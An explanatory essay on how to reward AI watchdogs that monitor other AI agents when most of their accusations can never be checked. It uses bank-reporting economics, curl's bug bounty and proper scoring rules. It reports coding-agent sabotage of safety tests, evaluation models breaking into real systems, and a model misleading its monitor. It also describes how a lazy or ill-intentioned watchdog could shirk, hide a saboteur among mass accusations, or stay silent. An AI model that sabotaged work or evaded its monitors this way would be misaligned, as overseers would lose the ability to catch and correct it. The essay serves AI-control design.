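# Incentives for watchdog AIs whose accusations cannot be verified

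## What a watchdog AI is and why its accusations go unconfirmed

A watchdog AI is an AI system whose task is to report dangerous behaviour by other AI systems. It reviews what those systems write and do, and when something looks wrong it alerts the people responsible, who can then investigate, shut the accused system down or ignore the alert. Developers use watchdogs because AI systems now produce far more work than people can read. Developers train AI systems with numerical rewards, which make the rewarded behaviour more frequent. The natural way to train a watchdog would be to reward it for being right, but for most of its alerts nobody ever finds out whether it was.

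Suppose a software company runs many coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise programs with little human help, and a watchdog reads the log of every job. The watchdog reports that an agent working on the company's safety tests is planning sabotage by weakening a test so that a dangerous model will later pass it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used "sabotage" in a similar sense in a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, to mean that an AI inside an organisation uses its access, on its own, to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave altering the results of safety research as an example, and it was using that same model heavily for coding.

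The watchdog's report about the agent is an accusation, a claim that a particular system has behaved, or would behave, dangerously. The sabotage is the violation, the dangerous behaviour that the watchdog exists to report. If the agent had no such plan, the accusation is a false alarm. If some other agent did have one and the watchdog kept quiet, that is a miss. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors of this kind, expresses the two errors as rates:

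- miss rate = missed violations ÷ all violations
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless cases

A false alarm rate of 1% means that the watchdog accuses one in a hundred harmless agents, not that one in a hundred of its accusations is false.

Such watchdogs are already in use. Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. The security blog rud.is (2026), discussing Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, noted that a second stage of software filters out false positives and passes only about 50 agent runs a week to researchers for manual review.

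### Where the idea comes from

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the blog Cold Takes, used the word "watchdog" for such systems in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). He imagined a company, Magma, that was about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, and proposed that it rely on "checks and balances" among many AI systems with different abilities and incentives. Some would flag and explain when other systems were deceiving people, perhaps with access to those systems' internal states. He argued that a watchdog may "think like" the system it watches. It needs only that system's unusual abilities to notice the same openings for deception, even if it is no smarter than people in general. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a plainer version of the proposal on Cold Takes, added that the audited system should be rewarded for answers that people rate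 highly, and the auditor for compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading.

Karnofsky also saw that if one AI system accuses another of deception, people still have to work out which of the two is deceiving them. Cold Takes compared this to an eight-year-old who asks one adult to watch for signs that a second adult is lying. If the first adult accuses the second and the second denies it, the child has to decide whom to believe, and Karnofsky was unsure whether the child could.

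By then, computer scientists had worked out, with proofs, how to pay software agents to monitor each other. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a platform on which many independent agents post content and checking every post centrally may cost too much. Posting costs one token. Agents earn tokens by checking one another's posts, but only when they find a violation. If a fraction *b* of posts break the rules, a checker earns 1/*b* tokens for each violation it finds, so it earns one token per check on average, enough to pay for one post. In their simulations, one post in five broke the rules, so a checker earned five tokens for each violation it found.

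When violations are accidental, this scheme has an equilibrium (a state in which no agent gains appreciably by changing its own behaviour) where agents check every post and catch every violation, but no equilibrium has perfect enforcement when agents break the rules deliberately for gain. If checkers caught everything, agents would stop committing violations, the checkers would earn nothing and stop checking, and agents would then gain from violations again. The platform can still keep violations rare. If a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad one is worth κ, the platform sends a share 1 − 1/κ of posts to a checker. A violator then gets κ with probability 1/κ, which averages 1, the same as an honest post earns. With κ = 4, that means checking three posts in four. The designer can make the rate of violations as low as they like but not zero, because checkers need some violations to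 earn anything.

All of this depends on Alechina and colleagues' explicit assumption that a checker that finds a violation can produce a "witness", which is evidence that others can verify in almost no time and nobody can dispute. For a defamatory post, the witness is the post itself. A checker that invents a violation has no witness to show and earns nothing, so it has no reason to lie.

A coding agent's plan to weaken a test next month comes with no such evidence, so the payment rule would tempt the watchdog to make false accusations. If one case in 10,000 contained a violation, a find would earn 10,000 tokens, and the watchdog could collect them by inventing a violation. A 2017 paper by the same researchers dropped the assumption of such evidence and compared checkers' reports with one another. But it defined a violation as a post that most of the community would consider unacceptable,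 and whether an agent is planning sabotage does not depend on what most observers think.

### Why an accusation may stay open

The accusation is hard to confirm partly because it concerns what the agent *would* do, perhaps only in rare conditions, such as when it has write access to the safety tests and no person will review the change for a week. To check, people would have to stage those conditions, and a capable agent may notice the staging. Cold Takes compared this to the problem King Lear faced when he had to judge how his daughters would treat him once they held power from how they treated him while he still held it.

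An alignment assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 shows how hard such staging is. It covers four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the tests as sealed off from the internet, but Claude models reached the real internet and broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. None of them had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic then built a test that did. Claude Mythos 5, the worst-behaved model, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic was cautious about what this implied for the real world.

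Investigators may also be unable to reproduce the evidence. If the software company reruns its coding agent from the moment of the alarm and the agent does nothing suspicious, that does little to show that the alarm was false. In one of the incidents, a research model broke off its attack once it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the run from earlier points, the model went on attacking in most replays. Good behaviour in any single run, original or replayed, may therefore be luck. The replays also could not perfectly recreate the original environment, and small changes in how investigators phrased a question changed the model's answers.

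Intent is even harder to confirm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the first three incidents to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. Its interpretation of the motive changed within two months even though it had complete logs of attacks that had already happened. An investigator has less evidence when a log contains only a plan, or hints of one.

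Accusations also go unconfirmed because a company cannot spend weeks investigating each of several thousand. An investigation here means a check by trusted people or tools that settles whether an accusation is true. To look for further incidents, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and ended up with the same four incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate those four over an initial eight weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* observed that almost no other developer could carry out forensic work on that scale. These incidents were also easier to find because they left traces that software can search for, such as public IP addresses.

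Finally, acting on an accusation can destroy the means of testing it, so the accusations that people take most seriously are among the least likely to be confirmed or refuted. Suppose the software company believes the watchdog and revokes the agent's access. If no sabotage follows, the company still can't tell whether it stopped a saboteur or the agent was harmless all along. On the platform that Alechina and colleagues studied, anyone can still read a discarded post, but sabotage that never took place leaves nothing to examine. The company could let the agent carry on under close observation, but then it either runs the risk it wanted to avoid or moves the agent into a controlled setting, where the agent may behave differently.

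### A million cases

An example with invented figures shows how far investigation can get, since nobody knows the real ones. The watchdog reviews 1,000,000 jobs, of which 100 are violations, so the base rate (the share of reviewed jobs that are violations) is one in 10,000. It catches 90% of the violations and has a false alarm rate of 1%.

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdog accuses | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
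| Watchdog stays silent | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 accusations, 90 are true, or 0.9%, even though this watchdog is good by most standards. There are so many more harmless cases than violations that the 1% of harmless cases it flags far outnumber the 90% of violations it catches.

If the company can afford 200 investigations and picks the accusations at random, it should expect to find 1.8 real violations on average, with a roughly one-in-six chance of finding none. That leaves 9,889 accusations open, of which about 88 are true. Rud.is reports that 50 reviews a week reach Anthropic's researchers. At that rate, reviewing all the accusations would take almost four years.

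Karnofsky hoped that some watchdogs would be "high-precision", with warnings so reliable that a single one could be enough. For even half of the accusations in this example to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, a factor of 111. To learn from real cases that a watchdog had reached that rate, people would first have to find out whether many of its accusations were true. Karnofsky also suggested that if people were overwhelmed by disputes between AI systems that they could not adjudicate, this would at least be good evidence of a serious problem with the systems' goals. The example gives some reason to doubt this, because the company would receive 10,000 accusations even if there were no violations, compared with 10,089 when there are 100.

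Cases in which the watchdog raises no concern get even less scrutiny than its accusations. There are 989,911 of these cases, including the ten misses, and a company short of investigators has little reason to check them. If it spent its 200 investigations on them, it would have about a one in 500 chance of finding even one miss. It would need about 99,000 investigations to expect to find one.

So misses tend to come to light by accident. Anthropic began its review of 141,006 test runs in July 2026 only because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in by its own models. The earliest of the three incidents it found dated from April, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The review also overlooked a set of transcripts, and a fourth incident, from January, surfaced in August, when Anthropic was gathering material to share with METR.

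### Mistaken, lazy or ill-intentioned

A watchdog may miss a problem by mistake or hide it deliberately, and these failures look alike from outside. Anthropic tested whether some of its new offline monitors would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Nothing suggests that this monitor was trying to hide anything.

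A watchdog may be lazy, meaning that training has taught it to collect its reward with as little work as possible. Suppose the company rewards it for the share of its verdicts that are correct. A watchdog that never reads a log and never accuses anyone is right in 99.99% of the million cases, while the diligent one in the table is right in 99.0%. The idle one therefore earns more, unless the penalties reflect how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm. Partial idleness is harder to spot. If the watchdog makes less effort and catches 50 violations instead of 90, with the same number of false alarms, 200 random investigations of its accusations will turn up one real case on average instead of about two, a drop that nobody could distinguish from bad luck.

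A watchdog AI may also mislead people deliberately. Cold Takes raised the possibility that auditors best serve their own unintended aims by not warning people about the most important problems they find. Such a watchdog could faithfully report 89 of the 90 violations it finds and leave out the one that matters to it. It could also accuse a harmless agent that stands in its way, and one deliberate false alarm would not stand out among 9,999 honest ones.

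A remedy for one kind of watchdog can encourage bad behavior in another. A bonus for each accusation may lead a lazy watchdog to look harder or to accuse at random, and it rewards an ill-intentioned one for accusations it already wanted to make. Heavy penalties for false alarms make a mistaken watchdog more careful but give an ill-intentioned one an excuse to stay silent. The company has to choose its reward before it knows which kind of watchdog it has, and in most cases it will not find out afterwards.

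## Penalties for misses and for false alarms

A penalty for a watchdog's mistakes should reflect what those mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a coding agent is planning sabotage. If the company acts against the agent, for instance by revoking its access, it may be disrupting harmless work, at a cost of C_false. If it does nothing, it may be leaving a saboteur alone, at a cost of C_miss. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average and doing nothing costs *p* × C_miss, so acting is cheaper when

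*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

The right-hand side is the intervention threshold, the probability of a violation above which acting leads to a smaller average loss than not acting. If a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. At *p* = 20%, the average loss is 0.8 from acting and 1.8 from waiting. At *p* = 5%, it is 0.95 from acting and 0.45 from waiting. At the threshold, nine out of ten agents that the company acts against are harmless, but the average loss is 0.9 whether it acts or waits.

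If the watchdog can answer only yes or no, the company never sees *p*. The watchdog applies its own threshold, which the penalties determine.

If the company penalises only misses, the watchdog risks a penalty by staying silent but never by accusing, so it does best to accuse every agent that it isn't certain is harmless. It then never misses a violation, but the company learns nothing from its accusations. If the company penalises only false alarms, the watchdog does best to accuse only when it is certain, so in practice it never accuses anyone.

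Penalising both errors in proportion to their harm, 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, produces the right threshold of 10% only if the company discovers both kinds of error equally often, and it won't. In the million-case example, the company could investigate 200 of 10,089 accusations, or about 2%. Suppose it also checks one in 10,000 of the cases where the watchdog stayed silent. If the watchdog assigns probability *p* to sabotage, its expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × 0.02 × 1 for accusing and *p* × 0.0001 × 9 for staying silent. Accusing has the lower expected penalty only when *p* is above 0.02 ÷ 0.0209, or about 96%. The watchdog therefore does better by staying silent about an agent it considers 90% likely to be a saboteur, even though the penalties are proportional to the harm.

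The company can correct for this by dividing each penalty by the relevant investigation rate, which makes it 50 for a false alarm and 90,000 for a miss. The average penalties are then right again. But the watchdog in the example makes ten misses per million cases, and the company would find only about one miss per billion cases. Training works through the rewards and penalties a system receives, so the watchdog would learn very little from such a rare penalty, however large.

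Overseers may therefore be tempted to forgive false alarms and heavily punish any miss that comes to light, as governments have done with banks for decades.

### Why heavy fines make banks report everything

Banks must tell the authorities about transactions that look like money laundering, the transfer of money to hide its criminal origin or to fund a crime. In the United States, a bank may be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be laundering, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Előd Takáts studied the effects of this arrangement in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*. Both the working paper (Takáts 2006) and the journal version (Takáts 2011) recommend lowering the fines and charging banks for reporting.

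The bank in Takáts's model is in much the same position as a watchdog AI. It has to spend effort on monitoring before it knows anything, and even then it is never certain. It either files a report or doesn't, and a short form can't convey how suspicious it was. Nobody can check afterwards what the bank knew, because the local information behind its judgement can't be reproduced. The government can therefore fine the bank only for failing to report a transaction that proved to be laundering, not for ignoring its own suspicions.

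The model covers a single transaction, which is laundering with probability α. The bank can pay *m* to monitor it and receive a signal, high or low. The signal has precision δ, meaning that it is high with probability δ if the transaction is laundering and low with probability δ if the transaction is honest. After seeing the signal, the bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it *c*. The government sees only whether there is a report, then chooses its probability *I* of uncovering the truth, at a cost of *kI*². If it uncovers laundering, it prosecutes and recovers ρ*h*, where *h* is the harm done and ρ is the share of that harm that prosecution undoes. It also fines the bank *F* if the bank had not reported the transaction.

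Ideally, the bank monitors every transaction and reports only those with a high signal. The government then investigates reported transactions often and unreported ones rarely. Its best investigation probability for an unreported transaction is

I₀ = α(1 − δ)ρh ÷ [2k(α + δ − 2αδ)]

Takáts showed that this outcome holds only if the fine lies between a lower limit *F*\* and an upper limit *F*\*\*:

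F\* = [(1 − α − δ + 2αδ)c + m] ÷ (αδI₀)

F\*\* = (α + δ − 2αδ)c ÷ [α(1 − δ)I₀]

If the fine is below *F*\*, the bank would rather risk it than pay for monitoring. A fine above *F*\*\* leads the bank to report everything rather than risk leaving anything out.

The following example applies Takáts's formulas to invented inputs, so the results are not figures from his paper. Suppose one transaction in ten is laundering (α = 0.1), the signal is right 90% of the time (δ = 0.9), and ρ*h* = 100, *k* = 50, *c* = 1 and *m* = 0.5. Then 18% of transactions give a high signal, and half of those are laundering. The other 82% give a low signal, and 1.2% of those are laundering. The government does best to investigate 50% of the reported transactions and 1.2% of the unreported ones.

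For each transaction, the bank pays 0.5 for monitoring and an average of 0.18 for reports, for a total of 0.68. In return, it avoids a fine whenever the transaction is laundering, the signal shows it, and the government would have found out. The probability that all three hold is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.012, or about 0.0011. The fine must therefore be at least 0.68 ÷ 0.0011, or about 620, to make monitoring worthwhile.

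Transactions with a low signal set the upper limit on the fine. If the bank leaves one unreported, there is a 1.2% chance that the transaction is laundering and a 1.2% chance that the government investigates it, so the bank faces about a one in 6,724 chance of a fine. A report costs 1, so once the fine exceeds 6,724, it is cheaper for the bank to report even these transactions.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of laundering prosecuted | Net benefit per transaction |
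|---|---|---|---|
| None | Neither monitors nor reports | 10% | 0.50 |
| 620 to 6,724 | Reports only high signals | 45% | 1.58 |
| Above 6,724 | Reports everything | 10% | −1.00 |

Net benefit here means the value recovered minus the cost of monitoring, reporting and investigating. If the fine is above the upper limit, the bank reports every transaction, which Takáts called "crying wolf". The government then prosecutes no more laundering than it would with no reports, because in both cases it doesn't know where to look. Net benefit is also lower than with no fines, because the bank has paid for the monitoring and reporting.

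In the model, the right fine also falls as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates more unreported transactions and a bank is more likely to pay for each omission. If ρ*h* rises from 100 to 150 in the example, the range of fines that work drops to between about 413 and 4,483. A fine of 6,000, which worked before, now makes the bank report everything. Takáts therefore thought that the United States may have erred when it raised fines after the attacks of September 2001. A company that becomes more worried about sabotage and checks more of the cases its watchdog doesn't report would likewise have to lower the penalty for each miss, although it would probably be inclined to raise it.

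### When a report costs almost nothing

In the example a report costs twice as much as monitoring. Cut its cost from 1 to 0.05 and the lower limit becomes about 464 while the upper limit drops to about 336. No fine satisfies both. Any fine large enough to make the bank monitor is also large enough to make it report everything. Takáts gives the general condition for a workable fine to exist:

m ≤ (1 − α)(2δ − 1)c ÷ (1 − δ)

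With the example's prior and precision, monitoring can cost at most 7.2 times as much as a report. If monitoring costs 0.5, a report has to cost at least 0.07.

A watchdog AI probably fails this condition. An accusation takes only a few lines to write, while reading a long log takes a lot of computation. If the company doesn't charge the watchdog for computation, accusing and reading the log are both free, and even the smallest fine for misses makes it accuse everyone.

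Language models also break one of Takáts's assumptions. A US report runs to three pages and requires details, so he assumed that a bank that hadn't monitored a transaction couldn't report it. A language model can write three plausible pages about a log that it never read. If the bank in the example could do the same at a reporting cost of 1, the highest workable fine would drop from 6,724 to about 2,624. And the lowest reporting cost at which any fine works would rise tenfold, from about 0.07 to about 0.69. (This extension of the model is not in Takáts's paper.)

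Takáts's remedy is a reporting fee, a fixed charge for each report whether or not it proves correct. In the example, a fee of 0.95 on top of the natural cost of 0.05 restores the original range of fines. He justified the fee on the grounds that each report makes all the others less informative, and a bank doesn't otherwise pay for this. He also suggested returning the money to the banking industry, so that banks as a group would lose nothing while each still had a reason to file fewer reports.

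For a watchdog AI, the company subtracts the fee from its reward for each accusation. Suppose that each miss lowers the watchdog's reward by 9 on average, after allowing for how rarely the company finds one. With a fee of 0.9, the watchdog gains from accusing when 9*p* is greater than 0.9, so it accuses when *p* is above 10%, which is the intervention threshold. A penalty for false alarms could produce the same threshold, but only if the company investigated accusations to find out which were false. The company can charge a fee without knowing whether the accusation is true, so fees are well suited to accusations that nobody can verify.

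The company still has to investigate some of the cases where the watchdog stays silent. If it never does, the watchdog is never penalized for a miss, and any fee for making an accusation gives it a reason to stay silent.

### What happened with real banks

Takáts compared the model with US data from 1996, when suspicious activity reports began, to 2004. Total fines and restitution payments for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from deposit-taking banks grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Over the same period, estimates of the amount of money laundered barely changed. Prosecutions rose until 1999 and then declined. By 2005 FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, was complaining that banks increasingly filed them to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious.

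All of this matches the model's predictions, but it is weak evidence that fines were the cause. The figures are national totals over eight years, with no comparison group that faced lower fines. FinCEN did not begin fining banks for failing to report until 2002, three years after prosecutions had peaked. Prosecutors may also have had other reasons to bring fewer laundering cases, especially after 2001. Takáts described the evidence as scattered and offered his policy advice only as suggestions for debate.

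An Italian study had a better design. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used quarterly data on 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, of which supervisors inspected 325. It compared the change in each inspected bank's reporting after its inspection with the change at uninspected banks over the same months, giving more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, region, type and earlier reporting. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the reports, rates the risk of each from 0 to 5, so the researchers could look at quality as well as quantity.

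After an inspection, banks filed about 18% more reports. The average bank filed about 1.6 more low-rated reports per quarter and 1.7 more high-rated ones, and the share of high-rated reports did not change significantly. This suggests that banks were not crying wolf, which would have added mostly low-rated reports. The increase came almost entirely from banks that supervisors had disciplined, with anything from a letter of reprimand to a fine. Inspections that led to no discipline had no clear effect.

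This result shows that punishing silence doesn't always lead to a surge of worthless reports. It is compatible with Takáts's model, which predicts that stronger penalties improve reporting until they reach an upper limit, because the penalties on Italian banks in 2012 may have been below that limit. The banks' ratings of their own reports call for some caution. After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they rated high-risk but only 7% more that they rated low-risk, while the intelligence unit saw no such shift. Gara and colleagues thought that the banks might sincerely have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or might have wanted to look as though they were. A company that asks its watchdog AI how serious each accusation is would face the same uncertainty.

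*Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) found more signs of crying wolf in an earlier period in Italy. In 2009 Italy stopped giving banks fixed criteria for what to report and asked them to judge the risk themselves, aiming to cut useless reports. The researchers analysed 412 yearly observations of Italian provinces from 2009 to 2012 and concluded that banks had instead lowered the amount of evidence they required before reporting. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the laundering reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. The rate fell to 4.0% in 2011, which the researchers attributed to a new computer system at the unit rather than to better reports. They suggested that banks over-reported because the law punished them for failing to report but not for reporting too much.

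Their measure of how much evidence banks required is based on the number of reports relative to local crime, so it would fall whenever reports rose, whatever the reason. The dismissal rates are more direct evidence, but they are national figures for five years. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues also concluded that misses had declined, but they had no data on misses and inferred this from their theoretical model. All of this research lacks data on misses, because researchers can count reports, ratings, dismissals and prosecutions but not the laundering that banks failed to report.

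Other countries also moved from fixed criteria to judgement, with different results. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues cite a comparison in which excessive reporting fell and quality improved in the Netherlands, while reports multiplied and quality suffered in the United States. Gara and colleagues recount the explanation that Dutch supervisors taught banks what they wanted to see, whereas US authorities relied on harsh sanctions. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this explanation, but the Dutch experience suggests that a designer can do more than change the size of the penalty. The equivalent of Dutch supervision for a watchdog AI would be feedback on which of its accusations were useful, which the company can give only for the few it investigates.

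### Curl and the flood of bug reports

Software security offers a more recent case, in which the reporters used AI. A bug bounty is a reward that a software project pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, began paying bounties in 2019 through the reporting platform HackerOne. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a blog post by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how the programme failed. Curl had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and for years more than 15% of submissions had proved real. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in long, convincing and often entirely invented reports written by AI. The maintainers had to spend time disproving each one. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026.

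Curl paid only for confirmed flaws, so a false report earned nothing, but it also cost its sender almost nothing. Curl's average reward was about $1,150, so a report with a one in 20 chance of being right was worth about $57 to its sender, far more than the cost of asking a language model to write it. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". With enough work, curl's maintainers could establish whether nearly any report was true, which a company with a watchdog cannot do.

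Many people advised Stenberg to charge for submissions. He declined, though he didn't rule out a fee later. He wrote that international payments and disputed charges would create work, and that a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws. A watchdog AI's fee can be deducted from its reward, so only the worry about deterring true reports applies to it.

A deposit can be gentler than a fee because an honest reporter can get it back. If curl had asked for $128 with each report and returned it only for confirmed flaws, a sender would have needed at least a 10% chance of being right to break even, assuming the maintainers judged every report. Suppose instead that a company takes a deposit of 1 with each of its watchdog's accusations but investigates only 2% of them. If it returns the deposit only when an investigation confirms the accusation, a watchdog that is always right still loses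 an average of 0.98 per accusation, so the deposit is effectively a fee. If it returns the deposit unless an investigation refutes the accusation, a watchdog that is always wrong loses an average of only 0.02 per accusation.

Stenberg also tried to hold individual reporters to account. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, reported from one of his talks that he added a form asking senders whether they had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then the admissions stopped. Senders who were banned could return the next day under a new account. Public shaming helped a little. Any system based on track records has these weaknesses when new identities are easy to create. A company controls how many watchdogs it runs and can keep a permanent record for each, so a watchdog can't escape its record by changing identity. But 200 investigations are too few to tell a diligent watchdog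 from a lazy one.

Quotas limit the number of reports directly. Stenberg wanted a platform that could restrict how often a person submits, and in July 2026 curl set a quota of zero. According to *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a post on the software company Pinggy's blog, the project announced that it would accept no vulnerability reports for five weeks, to give its maintainers a rest. A watchdog's quota could be set at the number of accusations the company can investigate. A watchdog limited to 200 accusations has a reason to choose the 200 strongest, and the company can check them all. But a quota doesn't adjust to the number of violations, so if 300 agents turn to sabotage in one month, at least 100 of them go unreported.

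It is hard to tell whether ending the bounty worked. Submissions dried up at first, but daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* reports that by spring curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the rate of 2025, although it no longer paid for them. The submissions were also much better, with the share of confirmed vulnerabilities back at 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". HackerOne's figures showed no comparable increase at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, so money alone did not explain the flood.

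Better AI tools got rid of most invented reports but not the tendency to exaggerate. Curl later signed up for a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source programs, and daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the results of its first batch. The service reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which curl's maintainers confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were genuine bugs that posed no real security risk, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards and recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned of. Stenberg considered the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager" to call something a vulnerability. The low rate is partly due to curl having recently raised its bar for what counts as one. No bounty was involved, and the AI system faced no penalty for its reports. It set its threshold for an accusation well below where the maintainers would have put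 it.

### Do fees silence true reports?

Stenberg's objection to charging applies to every remedy in this section. A fee, deposit or quota stops some false reports by making reporting less attractive, so it must stop some true ones too. Shortly before that first batch, an Anthropic researcher had used the company's scanner to find a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. A charge that discouraged the scanner's 40 mistaken claims might have discouraged that report as well.

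In Takáts's model, losing some true reports is worth accepting. When the fine is in the workable range, the bank doesn't report the 10% of laundering that gives a low signal. If it reported everything, the government would receive those reports too, but it would prosecute only 10% of laundering instead of 45%, because it couldn't tell the true reports from the false ones.

The fee can be too high. With a fine of 1,000 in the example, the arrangement works as long as a report costs the bank between about 0.15 and 3.3 in total. Above 3.3, the bank stops monitoring, and the government loses the strong reports as well as the weak ones. The range is quite wide, but to work out where it lies, a company would have to know how precise its watchdog is and how often violations occur, and it knows neither with any confidence.

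If the penalty for a miss grows with the harm, a flat fee for each accusation needn't suppress faint suspicions of something catastrophic, which are the ones a company most needs to hear. With a fee of 0.9 and an average penalty of 9 for a miss, the watchdog accuses once the probability of a violation reaches 10%. If a different violation would be ten times as harmful and the average penalty for missing it is 90, the same fee leads the watchdog to accuse at 1%. The company should not reduce the fee for accusations that the watchdog labels as serious, because the watchdog could then label all of them that way. Bug hunters already do something similar. According to LWN's account of Stenberg's talk, they mark every report as critical in the hope of a large payment.

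All of this assumes that the watchdog cares only about its score. A watchdog that wants a particular act of sabotage to succeed can exploit a system that punishes only misses. It accuses the saboteur along with 10,000 harmless agents, knowing that the company can investigate only 200 of them. There is a 98% chance that the company won't investigate the saboteur, and the watchdog can't be penalized for a miss because it did report it. A quota of 200 accusations prevents this, since the company can check them all. To protect the saboteur, the watchdog then has to leave it off the list and risk the penalty for a miss. But that penalty averages 9, the same as for an honest mistake, and the watchdog will stay silent if it values the sabotage more than that.

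## Paying for calibrated probabilities when few cases are investigated

A watchdog that can only accuse or stay silent cannot report much of what it knows. If its threshold is 10%, it makes the same accusation against an agent it considers 12% likely to be a saboteur as against one it considers 95% likely. If it reported the probabilities instead, the company could choose its own threshold, or several. It might restrict an agent's access at 10% and shut the agent down for good at 90%. Weather forecasters have long argued for reporting probabilities. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes a 1993 warning by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that ignoring uncertainty generally brings "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

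Probabilities also help the company choose which accusations to investigate. In the million-case example, investigating 200 of the 10,089 accusations at random would find about two of the 90 true ones. Suppose the watchdog can tell strong accusations from weak ones, and gives 100 accusations a probability of 50% and the other 9,989 a probability of 0.4%. If those probabilities are right, the company can investigate the 100 strong accusations and 100 of the rest, and will find about 50 true ones.

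A watchdog's probabilities are calibrated if about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% are violations, and likewise for every other probability. But a watchdog can be perfectly calibrated without reading any logs, by reporting the base rate of violations, 0.01%, for every case. Its reports should therefore also be as close to 0 or 1 as the evidence allows, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls sharpness.

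### Why honesty minimises the Brier penalty

The most obvious penalty for a wrong probability discourages the watchdog from reporting what it believes. Suppose the company counts a violation as 1 and a harmless case as 0, and sets the penalty equal to the distance between the watchdog's report and the outcome. A watchdog that believes the probability of a violation is 0.3 then gets an average penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.3, but only 0.3 if it reports 0. It minimizes its average penalty by rounding every probability below one half down to 0 and every probability above one half up to 1, so the company learns only whether the watchdog thinks a violation is more likely than not.

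Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau knew this problem from forecasters who found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the distance. If the watchdog believes *p* and reports *r*, then

average Brier penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The watchdog's report affects only the (*r* − *p*)² term, not *p*(1 − *p*). That term is zero if the watchdog reports its actual estimate, *p*, and positive otherwise. At *p* = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0.30 for a report of 0.

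The term *p*(1 − *p*) gives the watchdog a reason to work. Suppose it starts out 30% sure, and reading the log would leave it either 90% or 5% sure. Its average penalty would fall from 0.21 to 0.06, so it gains from reading the log if it minds the effort less than a penalty of 0.15.

Brier tried the score on ten actual rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice the penalty used here.) He also listed 85 forecasts by confidence. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. The score gives forecasters a reason to be calibrated, but they still have to learn how.

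The Brier penalty is one of many proper scoring rules, which pay a reporter the most on average when it states the probability it believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general description of these rules and Savage (1971) with making them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery gave a simpler and more general version of the theorem in a report that became a journal article in 2007.

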